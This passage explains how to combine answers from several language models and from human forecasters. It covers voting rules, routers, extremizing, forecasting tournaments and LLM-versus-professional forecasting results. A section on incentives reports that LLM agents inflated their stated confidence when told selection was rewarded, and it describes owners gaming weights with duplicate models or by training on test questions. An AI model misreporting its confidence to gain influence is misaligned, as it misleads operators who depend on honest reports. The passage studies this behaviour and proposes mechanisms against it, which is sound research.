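Chen generalises the figure for "at least one model right" into a limit. Let β be the share of questions that every member gets wrong. Like a plain vote, a weighted vote or a router can only return an answer that some member gave, so none of them can have an accuracy above 1 − β. The most that it can add to the best single model is therefore

$$\Pr(\text{best model wrong})-\beta$$

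| Test | Models | Best single model | At least one right | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 98.4% | 7.9 points |
| MATH-500 | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 11.2 points |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 9.6 points |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 100% | 15.4 points |

The last three rows are Chen's. The programming figure rests on only 63 problems, five of which defeated every model.

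This allows an inexpensive test before anyone builds a combined system. An operator grades the models' answers to a sample of questions, counts the questions that every model missed, and calculates the largest possible gain, with a margin for sampling error. If that gain wouldn't cover the cost of running several models, no rule of this kind is worth building. A large possible gain is much weaker evidence for building one, because the calculation doesn't show how to pick the right answer from those the models give.

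### Votes weighted by stated confidence

In confidence-weighted voting, each model gives an answer and a number for how confident it is. The system then adds up the numbers for each answer and returns the answer with the largest total. For example, five models might judge whether a contract allows a tenant to leave early.

| Model | Answer | Stated confidence | Right on past questions | Log-odds weight |
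|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 55% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 2 | yes | 60% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 3 | yes | 60% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 4 | no | 95% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 5 | no | 90% | 60% | 0.41 |

A majority vote gives "yes", by three votes to two. Weighting the votes by confidence gives "no", by 1.85 to 1.75. The weighting helps if models 4 and 5 are confident because they noticed a clause that the others missed, but it hurts if they express high confidence about everything. Their track records make the second explanation more likely, but a confidence-weighted vote doesn't use track records.

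Weighting votes by confidence works best when the confidences share a scale, as they do when one model produces all the answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small trial with 16 samples per question from GPT-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 for "very confident", "moderately confident" and "uncertain" beat a plain majority vote, and weighting by a confidence score from 0 to 10 did better still.

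Weighting answers by confidence helps only if right answers tend to come with higher confidence than wrong ones, and accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), two training methods produced models with almost the same accuracy on single answers, but confidence weighting consistently helped one method's models much more than the other's.

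Sakai and colleagues had their small model rate the probability that its own answers were true. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher rating only 47% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Agreement within a group of eight samples picked out the right answer about 70% of the time. So repeating the question can be a better way to measure a model's confidence than asking for a number.

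### Weights learned from past answers

A model's record on questions with known answers gives a more reliable weight. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and that the models err independently. A model that is right with probability *p* then multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by *p*/(1 − *p*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best possible rule is a vote in which each model has weight

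$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the contract example, "yes" now wins by 3.9 to 0.8. A model that is right 90% of the time outweighs five models that are each right 60% of the time, and a model that is right half the time has zero weight. If a model that errs is equally likely to give any of *m* wrong answers, its weight becomes ln(*pm*/(1 − *p*)). A model that does worse than random guessing has a negative weight, so its support for an answer counts against that answer.

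Log-odds weights fail when models share errors. Two copies of a model with a weight of 2.20 get a combined weight of 4.40, although the second copy adds no information. The weights can also become wrong when the questions change, because a model's record on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

Rozza and colleagues fitted these weights on half of their questions and tested them on the other half. With one answer per model, the weights raised the vote's score from 63.0% to 73.0%, still below the best single model. They then sampled each model eight times and divided its vote among the answers it gave. The vote then scored 71.4% with equal weights and 76.2% with the learned weights.

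They also estimated the weights without an answer key. The procedure starts with provisional answers based on the models' votes and estimates each model's reliability from how often it agrees with those answers. It then uses the reliabilities to revise the answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. This scored 76.9%, too close to 76.2% to show that either method is better.

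The method's 76.9% accuracy was about two points above that of the best single model. School arithmetic problems made up 8% of the questions but supplied roughly three quarters of that gain, because the model that was best overall was weak at arithmetic. The method assumes that the models' errors are independent. It gave its chosen answers an average probability of 99.1%, far above its accuracy, as one would expect if it counted repeated mistakes as independent evidence. If most of the models shared the same false beliefs, the provisional answers would contain them, and the models that held them would look reliable.

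### Choosing members that differ

An operator who can afford only a few models must choose which to include. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that if errors are independent and every model is right more than half the time, the best group of a given size consists of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, they instead add models one at a time, each time choosing the model whose answer would most reduce the uncertainty about the truth that remains given the answers of the models already chosen. This reduction is called conditional mutual information.

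They tested the method on true-or-false statements made from medical exam questions, with 12 models to choose from. The five most accurate models together were wrong on 17.0% of statements, and the five chosen for information were wrong on 16.3%. On statements from MMLU, the four most accurate models were wrong on 15.0%, and the four chosen for information on 14.4%. Most of the models that the method chose were both strong and from different developers. A rule that penalised similarity more heavily included some of the weakest models and did worse on the medical statements, getting about 17.3% wrong.

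These gains are small even compared with a single model. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on 16.9% of the medical statements in one run, so adding four models reduced the error by only about 0.6 percentage points. Larger groups did worse because the combining rule had to learn what each pattern of answers meant from 8,000 labelled statements, and thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns. With all 13, the error on MMLU rose to about 17.1%.

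Turkmen and colleagues also derive a floor that no number of models can get below. In their model of errors, each AI model has a hidden score on each question and errs when the score falls below a threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, any two models' scores have correlation ρ, and each model has accuracy *a*, the best possible rule applied to infinitely many models still errs at the rate

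$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-a)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With accuracy at 80% and a correlation of 0.55, the average in the medical data, the floor is about 13%. Since Chen found that this kind of model underestimates how often a large group fails together, the true floor may be higher.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, choose which models to combine without test questions. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' texts compress together than apart, since texts that share patterns compress better together. They then removed the part of the result that length and the mix of characters would explain. The remainder is meant to measure how differently two models construct their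 text, even when the meaning is similar.

Across ten benchmarks, they compared the 200 most diverse groups of five models with other groups of five of about the same accuracy. Per 100 questions, the diverse groups' majority votes gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 right ones, against 12.7 wrong and 71.6 right for the other groups. The remaining questions went unanswered because no answer had three votes. Choosing groups by this measure therefore removed about one wrong answer in ten, though partly because more questions went unanswered. The comparison doesn't show whether the diverse groups would beat their best member.

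### Routers

A router picks one model to answer each question. Developers train it on records of which models answered which past questions correctly. A simple version finds the past questions most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them. Routing uses much less compute than voting because only one model runs, and a weak model can't outvote a strong one. But the router has to choose before any model has answered.

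In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five differed by only 0.22 points on average, and the simple method just described was among the top two on every benchmark. Perfect routing, which would always pick a model with the right answer when one existed, would have scored 10.6 to 29.4 points higher than the best router.

The routers had learned which models are strong in general, which helps little when a usually weaker model is right. Questions that only a few models could answer accounted for between 53% and 81% of the gap to perfect routing. Lu and colleagues then gave eight of the routers ten times as much training data, larger text encoders and more thorough training, and accuracy rose by 1.24 points on average. To check whether lucky answers had inflated the figure for perfect routing, they counted a model as right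 only if most of ten samples were right. This lowered the figure from 82.7% to 81.7%.

*LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared routers across 33 models and 21 data sets, and similarly found that several, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the benchmark's averages. The best single model scored 68.0%, the best router 71.9% and perfect routing 91.6%, while one router scored only 61.3%. Picking the best model for each data set with hindsight would have scored 73.1%. The best router therefore achieved most of the gain available from matching models to broad topics, but almost none of the further gain that would require judging individual questions.

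In one of Chen's tests, GPT-5-mini read each question along with a summary of every model's strengths. It sent every question to the model that was best overall, so the gain from routing was zero.

### When members gain from more weight

These rules involve no payments, and they treat the models' reports as honest. That is reasonable when one operator runs every model and nothing depends on which model has the most influence. Suppose, however, that the five models in the contract example belong to competing companies, and the operator pays each company according to its model's weight.

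With confidence weighting, the owner of model 1 can instruct it to report 100% every time. Yes then wins by 2.20 to 1.85. If all five owners do this, the confidences carry no information and the rule becomes a majority vote. A company could gain influence over a majority vote by entering several copies of its model under different names. Weights based on records are harder to inflate, but an owner who obtained the labelled questions could train on them, and raising a measured accuracy from 90% to 99% would more than double the weight. If the weights are based on agreement between models, copies of the same model would make each other look reliable by agreeing.

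Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether models exaggerate their confidence when they are told it will be rewarded. Six agents running on three different models each proposed an answer or a source, and a coordinator passed on the two with the highest stated confidence. The researchers fixed the proposals in advance, so only the confidence could change. When the prompt described a reward for being selected, agents raised their stated confidence by an average of 22 percentage points compared with a neutral request, without any retraining. Among the agents eligible to cross the selection cutoff, 95.8% did.

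Adding a Brier penalty reduced the average exaggeration to 7 points, but 51.6% of the eligible agents still crossed the cutoff. The Brier score no longer made honesty the best policy, because it was only part of the agents' payoff. Suppose that being selected is worth *b*, that the agent must overstate its belief by *d* to be selected, and that the penalty has weight η. The overstatement raises the expected penalty by η*d*², so it pays whenever

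$$b>\eta d^2$$

With *b* at 0.04 and η at 1, any overstatement of less than 20 points brings a net gain. A heavier penalty shrinks that range but never eliminates it, because the penalty for a small enough overstatement is always less than the fixed benefit of being selected.

Zhou and colleagues propose subtracting the value of selection from the agent's payoff, leaving only the Brier score to maximise. A fuller version also deducts the loss each agent causes by displacing others. They tested both versions with a tool that showed agents the expected payoff of every possible report. With the Brier penalty alone, 75.3% of agents crossed the cutoff, compared with 2.1% with the subtraction and 0.8% with the fuller version. The subtraction works only if the operator knows what selection is worth to each participant. A company may value selection for the customers or publicity it brings, and the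 operator cannot directly observe that value.

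## Combining probability forecasts from people

Researchers worked out how to combine probability forecasts mostly by studying people who forecast elections, wars and economic events. Anyone can apply the resulting formulas to any set of probabilities, but how well the formulas work depends on what evidence the forecasters have and what they gain from the probabilities they report.

### Four averages of five forecasts

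Suppose five people each estimate the probability that a prime minister will leave office this year. The log odds of a forecast *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). They are zero at 50% and grow without limit as *p* approaches 100%.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Log odds | Past Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| C | 70% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| D | 80% | 1.39 | 0.20 |
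| E | 98% | 3.89 | 0.40 |

The mean forecast is 72.6% and the median is 70%. The average of the log odds is 1.35, which converts back to a probability of 79.4%. To weight by track record, an organiser might give each person a weight inversely proportional to their past Brier score, so A counts four times as much as E. The weighted mean is then 66.0%.

The log-odds average is the highest because E's forecast is close to 100%, and the log-odds scale gives such forecasts a large influence. If E said 99.9% instead of 98%, the log-odds average would rise to 87.5%, while the mean would rise by less than half a percentage point and the median would not change. A single forecast of 100% would make the log-odds average infinite, so anyone using it has to cap the forecasts first.

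When few questions have been resolved, weights based on forecasters' track records mostly reflect luck. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, note that many earlier studies found it extremely hard to do better than weighting all forecasters equally.

### Extremizing

All four averages lie within the range of the individual forecasts, but the best answer may lie outside it. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each reaches 70% after looking at some evidence. The evidence has moved each person's odds from 1 to 7/3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, someone who knew both would multiply the odds:

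$$\frac73\times\frac73=\frac{49}{9}\approx5.4$$

which is a probability of about 84%. If both forecasters read the same article, the second one adds nothing and the answer stays at 70%. The plain average gives 70% in both cases, and so do the median and the average of the log odds.

Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the average away from 50%. The usual formula turns an average *p* into

$$t(p)=\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}$$

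which multiplies the log odds of *p* by *a*. With *a* = 2, the formula turns 70% into 84%, and with *a* = 1 it changes nothing. For *n* people who start at 50% and hold entirely separate evidence, the right exponent for their average log odds would be *n*. Most groups fall somewhere in between, and the forecasts alone don't show where, since both people said 70% whether or not they had read the same article. Organisers therefore choose *a* by seeing what would have worked on past questions.

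Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, did this with 80 two-option questions from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They searched for the exponent that gave the lowest average Brier score, separately for people who rated themselves as more or less expert on each question.

| Group and average | Best exponent | Brier score before | Brier score after |
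|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Their first reason for extremizing is that errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. If the best available forecast is 90%, a person can err upwards by at most 10 points but downwards by as much as 90, so errors pull the mean towards 50%. This doesn't affect the median, which is why the median needs a smaller exponent. The second reason is that people who know they have seen only part of the evidence sensibly keep their forecasts closer to 50%, which affects the median too. Each person can be well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, while the group's average is still too cautious. The less expert group needed more extremizing, as expected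 if its members felt they were missing more evidence.

The improvements are probably a little overstated. Baron and colleagues chose each exponent using the same questions they scored it on. They also excluded as misleading one question whose mean forecast was on the wrong side of 50%, and extremizing makes such forecasts worse.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, average the log odds, then multiply the average by *a*. They derived the formula from a statistical model of how experts' forecasts scatter, which lets them estimate *a* from the likelihood of past data. On forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 experts, the formula beat several common methods. According to the post *Aggregating forecasts*, the model's assumptions about the scatter did not fit the real data, but the formula still had better Brier scores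 than the mean and the median.

A fitted exponent may work poorly on new questions or with different forecasters. Baron and colleagues also found cases where the best exponent was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were far too extreme. The formula above pushes forecasts away from 50%, which may be the wrong reference point. Suppose that 36% of similar questions have resolved yes, and that two people start from 36% and each reach 50% on separate evidence. Their combined evidence supports 64%, but the formula leaves their average of 50% unchanged.

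Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, tested this on 899 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. With recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the Brier score was 0.122 for the mean, 0.116 for the average log odds, and 0.111 for the average log odds with a fitted exponent of 1.55. An exponent that Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had derived without fitting it to data, about 1.73 for large groups, also scored 0.111. Pushing forecasts away from 36%, the share of questions that had resolved yes, instead of 50% improved the score to 0.106. Sevilla notes that nobody could have known this share in advance, although it had been fairly stable over time.

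### The Good Judgment Project

The tournament behind much of this research began in 2011. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, had five university-based groups compete to forecast world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. Its volunteers answered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and volunteers could update their forecasts as often as they liked.

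In the tournament's first year, the project randomly assigned about 2,200 people to receive no training, training in thinking through scenarios, or training in probability. The probability course taught people to look up how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Each course took about 45 minutes. The project also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see how others' forecasts were distributed, to work in an online team, or to trade in a prediction market. In the second year, the 60 best performers, about 2% of the total, were named superforecasters and formed five elite teams of 12.

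These are the average second-year scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question's run. They use Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, so halving them converts them to the modern scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.39 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.36 |
| Team, no training | 0.32 |
| Team, probability training | 0.28 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.19 |

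Training lowered the score by 0.03 or 0.04, and working in a team lowered it by 0.07 or 0.08. The superforecasters scored another 0.09 below the trained teams, but that gap has several causes. They were selected for skill, they worked with each other, and they made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members. The project left no comparable group of top performers in ordinary teams, so the data can't separate the effect of selection from the other causes. The superforecasters must have had some real skill when they were selected, because their results would have fallen back towards the average in the second year if the first year's had been luck, and they did not.

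Those scores are for individuals, whose forecasts the project then combined into one. Ungar and colleagues compared three adjustments to the plain mean: giving more weight to people who did well on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, reducing the weight of older forecasts over a few days, and extremizing with an exponent of 3 to 4. The test-based weights helped least and extremizing helped most. (In Sevilla's Metaculus data, weighting by recency alone improved the mean's Brier score from 0.138 to 0.122.) The adjusted team forecasts did best, ahead of the prediction market, which had beaten the unadjusted ones. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project beat the tournament's official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

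Good methods did not protect the teams from surprises. One question was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at around 20%, the historical rate, and lowered their forecasts as the months passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

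### Seeing other people's estimates

The success of teams seems to conflict with a well-known experiment from the same period. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students into groups of 12 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and answered each question five times. Between rounds, depending on the question, they saw nothing, the group's mean, or everyone's estimates. They earned money for accurate estimates but not for agreeing with each other.

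When the students could see others' estimates, their own estimates converged, but the error of the group's average barely changed. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so anyone relying on that range would have been more easily misled. The students still became more confident.

Part of the conflict disappears when we separate the error of individual forecasters from the error of their average. As shown earlier, the error of the average equals the members' average error minus their diversity. If diversity falls and the error of the average stays the same, the members' average error must have fallen by the same amount. In the earlier example, forecasts of 50% and 90% had an average Brier score of 0.13, and their mean scored 0.09. If both forecasters adopt the mean, their average score improves to 0.09, but the mean's own score stays the same. So the students in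 Lorenz's groups did get better individually. In the Good Judgment Project, people who saw the distribution of others' forecasts also had better individual scores than people who worked alone, but this could happen without any improvement in the crowd's average forecast.

That can't explain all of the teams' success, because Ungar and colleagues found that averages of team members' forecasts also beat averages of forecasts made alone. This is probably because team members exchanged evidence. Over several months, they posted news articles, explained their reasoning and criticised each other's. People who commented more tended to be more accurate, though keen people probably comment more and forecast better anyway. Lorenz's students had no internet access and could share only numbers, so a group had no more evidence in the fifth round than in the first.

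Even seeing only other people's numbers can help or hurt a group, depending on its first guesses. The students' first guesses at the number of murders had a mean of 838, inflated by a few huge guesses, while the true figure was 198. Their geometric mean, which Lorenz and colleagues used to judge the group, was 174. Showing people the mean, which was much too high, pulled the many low guesses up towards the truth, and Lorenz and colleagues think this explains why the group's error fell slightly in that condition. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends jointly on how the first estimates are distributed and how much a few people dominate the network.

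### A prize for first place

The Good Judgment Project paid people a flat fee, $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of their accuracy. But it also rewarded rank, listing the top 10% of each group on leader boards and giving the top 2% a title. As noted earlier, people who want to come first can benefit from exaggerating their forecasts, even under a proper scoring rule.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple case in which a prize for the best score rewards exaggeration. Two people forecast one event, and the better Brier score wins. The first person believes the event has an 80% chance, and the second believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first person wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first person reports 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which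 they think has an 80% chance. Exaggerating worsens their expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1825 but, by their own estimate, quadruples their chance of winning the prize.

Real contestants do this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, to forecast US college basketball games. He told Kaggle afterwards that he had modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

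When the closest numerical estimate wins, a forecaster's best strategy may be to misreport slightly. Suppose three people each think a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three honestly report 0.5, each has a one in three chance of winning. If one of them instead reports just under 0.5, that person wins whenever the quantity is lower than their report, which is nearly half the time.

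Exaggeration can even improve a plain average. Lichtendahl and colleagues showed in 2013 that, in one model of what forecasters know, the average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones, because the forecasters are in effect extremizing for the organiser. This benefit is unreliable, though, because contestants exaggerate by whatever amount improves their chances of winning, which need not match the amount of evidence the group is missing. An organiser who receives honest forecasts can fit the extremizing exponent instead.

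### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best choice. Such a rule has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can report any probability between 0 and 1, so some false reports must do just as well as the truth. Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds. For one event and *n* forecasters, person *i* wins with probability

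$$f_i=\frac1n+\frac1n\left(R_i-\bar R_{-i}\right)$$

where *R* is 1 minus the Brier score and the last term is the average *R* of everyone else. Person *i* can't affect the other people's scores, so the only way to raise the expected chance of winning is to raise the expected value of *R*, which an honest report does. The chances always add up to 1.

In the two-person example, someone who believes 80% now expects to win 50.5% of the time by being honest and 49.4% of the time by reporting 95%. Honesty gives the better odds, but the contest is close to a coin toss. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no mechanism that makes honesty the best strategy can do better at picking the more accurate of two forecasters on a single event. The problem is worse in larger contests because *f* can never exceed 2/*n*, so the best of 100 forecasters wins at most 2% of the time.

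When there are many events, an organiser can award one point per event by separate lottery and give the prize to the forecaster with the most points. If the events are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of events grows. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly if they also believe the events are independent.

The number of events needed to identify the best forecaster can be very large. With one perfect forecaster and 99 who are always certain and always wrong, the perfect forecaster can expect to have one point after 50 events, and about nine of the others will have two or more. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, proved that the number of events required grows in proportion to *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of forecasters. If everyone were honest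 anyway, picking the forecaster with the highest total score would need a number of events that grows only with log *n*.

We can apply their formulas to the 2017 basketball contest, which had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events. Suppose the organiser wants to be 95% sure that the mean squared distance between the winner's forecasts and the true probabilities is at most 0.1 greater than the best entrant's. If entrants report honestly and the highest score wins, about 1,800 events are enough to guarantee this. For the lottery method, the same guarantee requires about 2.3 million. These are worst-case figures, and a real contest might need far fewer events.

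Frongillo and colleagues close most of the gap by accepting reports that are nearly honest. Their method still draws the winner at random, with probabilities that favour high total scores but respond only gradually to any single report, so a small exaggeration can't swing the contest the way it can when the top score wins outright. The number of events required again grows only with log *n*. Entrants may still gain by shading their forecasts a little, but any report further than a set distance from their true belief gives them a worse chance of winning than some other report would, whatever the other entrants do.

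## Combining forecasts from models, and from models with people

The first crowd of language models to seriously rival a human forecasting crowd combined its forecasts by taking a simple median. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) took 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024 and had 925 human forecasters. Within 48 hours of each question opening, they put it three times to each of 12 models, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models. They then compared the median of the models' answers with the human median from about the same time.

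The models' median forecast had an average Brier score of 0.20, and the people's had 0.19. The difference was far from significant, but 31 questions are too few to show much. A further test could only rule out a gap of more than about 0.08, which is large given that the human crowd beat a forecaster who always says 50% (and so scores 0.25) by only 0.06.

The median scored better than nine of the 12 models. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, which was better than the median, but not significantly. Five of the 12 scored about the same as always forecasting 50%, or worse, and the median gave their forecasts the same weight as GPT-4's.

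The models also leaned towards "yes". They gave it an average probability of 57%, but only 45% of the questions resolved "yes". Schoenegger and colleagues compare this to people's tendency to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content. Taking the median forecast can't remove a bias that most of the models share.

### Showing the model the crowd's forecast

In a second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 each made a forecast, then saw the human median and could revise. The revisions improved GPT-4's Brier score from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. But Schoenegger and colleagues got a better score, about 0.12, by averaging each model's first forecast with the human median.

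Both models had revised roughly in proportion to their distance from the human median. In effect, each was computing a weighted average with a weight of its own choosing, and a fixed half-and-half split did better. (The comparison leaves open whether the human median would have done just as well alone.)

Whether half-and-half is a good rule depends on how accurate the two sides are. Let *m* and *h* be the Brier scores of the model and the human crowd, and let *c* be the average product of their errors. The average of the two forecasts then has a Brier score of

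$$\frac{m+h+2c}{4}$$

Averaging a model's forecasts equally with a crowd's is safe when the two are equally accurate. If the crowd is more accurate, the average beats it only when *c* is less than (3*h* − *m*)/2, where *h* and *m* are the mean squared errors of the crowd and the model, and *c* is the mean product of their errors.

Spiro (2026) reports in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 0.161 on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, while the human crowd scored 0.084 (lower is better). With those scores, an equally weighted average beats the crowd only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.39 (measured around zero, so that shared bias counts). A smaller weight on Claude could help at any correlation below 0.72. Anyone adding a much weaker forecaster to a strong crowd therefore needs to know how their errors are related, and should probably give the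 weaker forecaster less than half the weight.

### Ten good bots and 274 mixed ones

Models have since become much stronger, and they now search the news before they forecast. Metaculus tests them in its FutureEval tournaments, where forecasting bots compete against each other and against ten professional forecasters chosen for their track records. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question.

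On each question, the bot team's score against the professionals is

$$100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}$$

where each *p* is the probability the team gave to what actually happened. If the bots said 60%, the professionals said 70% and the event occurred, the bots score −15. An average of −0.26 is close to a tie. It had a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap could easily be six points in either direction.

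| Season | Bot team's score | Significant win for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

Choosing the "ten best" bots on the same questions used to compare them with professionals can bias the comparison, because some bots would be picked for their luck on those questions. Metaculus avoided this in the spring round, which Wilson described in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026). The bots answered 297 scored questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals had not seen, then compared the two teams on the shared 99. Each team's forecast was its members' median for questions with fixed options, and an average of their probability distributions for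 numerical questions.

The professionals had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots had 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

In the spring, small teams of bots did better than the top-ranked bot alone or larger teams. The top bot scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew from ten to about 50 bots, then levelled off. In the summer, the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, which means it typically gave the actual outcome about 89% of the probability that the professionals gave it.

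When errors are correlated, the effective number of judgements gets close to its limit within the first few members. Each bot added after that ranks lower, and the median moves towards a middling bot's forecast, since any ten bots out of 274 have less than 4% of the votes.

Some of the weaker bots were also very similar to each other. In the spring, Metaculus entered 65 bots of its own, all using the same prompt. Eleven of them ran the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools, so a single error in that model could count eleven times.

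A bot can itself be an ensemble. The best open-source entry that season, nostreambot, took the median of several leading models and included xAI's Grok because its errors were less correlated with the others'. It came 11th of 173, though a single ranking isn't enough to tell how much Grok contributed. Metaculus suggests that future tests combine strong bots that complement each other, and choosing bots by leaderboard rank alone doesn't select for that.

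The professionals were further ahead of the bots as individuals than as a team. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot on the shared questions, and in the summer they took the top four places and six of the top ten. The bots seem to have gained more from being combined, probably in part because the professionals had already read each other's forecasts, which left less disagreement for a median to average out.

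In the spring, an average of the two teams' forecasts would have scored about the same as the professionals alone. Under a log score, the average of two forecasts gets the mean of their scores plus a bonus that grows with their disagreement. That mean was 0.6 points below the professionals' score, and the spread of the results across questions implies a bonus of roughly half a point.

Open contests give similar but noisier results. In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete as individuals on about fifty questions a season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, describes a round in which people came first and second and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In the following round, bots held first, fourth and fifth place by 20 August, according to the leaderboard in de Neufville (2026), *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville, who works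 with Preseen, had written a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best people. In November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judged that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. The FutureEval results fit that judgement if it mostly means that AI forecasters equal top human performance rather than beat it.

### How far three companies' models err together

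Spiro measured the error correlation directly by giving the 568 Metaculus questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model was given the question and its background and returned a single number, without searching or explaining its reasoning. The correlations between their errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77. By the effective-number formula, the three models were equivalent to 1.18 independent forecasters. Spiro gives about 1.3, which is the maximum for any number of such models. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, as the older models had in 2024.

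Because the questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025, some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78.

Part of this correlation comes from chance rather than from the models' mistakes. If an event really has a 50% chance and two models both forecast 50%, they both miss by 0.5, in the same direction, whatever happens. Even forecasters with unrelated mistakes will therefore show correlated errors, because they all face the same outcome. The human crowd's Brier score of 0.084 gives a rough upper limit on how much of the error was due to chance. The variance of the models' errors was about 0.16, so chance alone could produce a correlation of about 0.5, but not the observed 0.77. The remainder must come from inaccuracies or gaps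 in what the models learned that they have in common. By the same rough arithmetic, the avoidable part of their errors still has a correlation of at least 0.5, which would make the three models worth at most 1.5 independent ones.

These models are old, and a bot that searches the news may make different mistakes from a model answering from memory. The direction of the change isn't obvious, because searching gives the models more evidence but may lead them all to the same articles.

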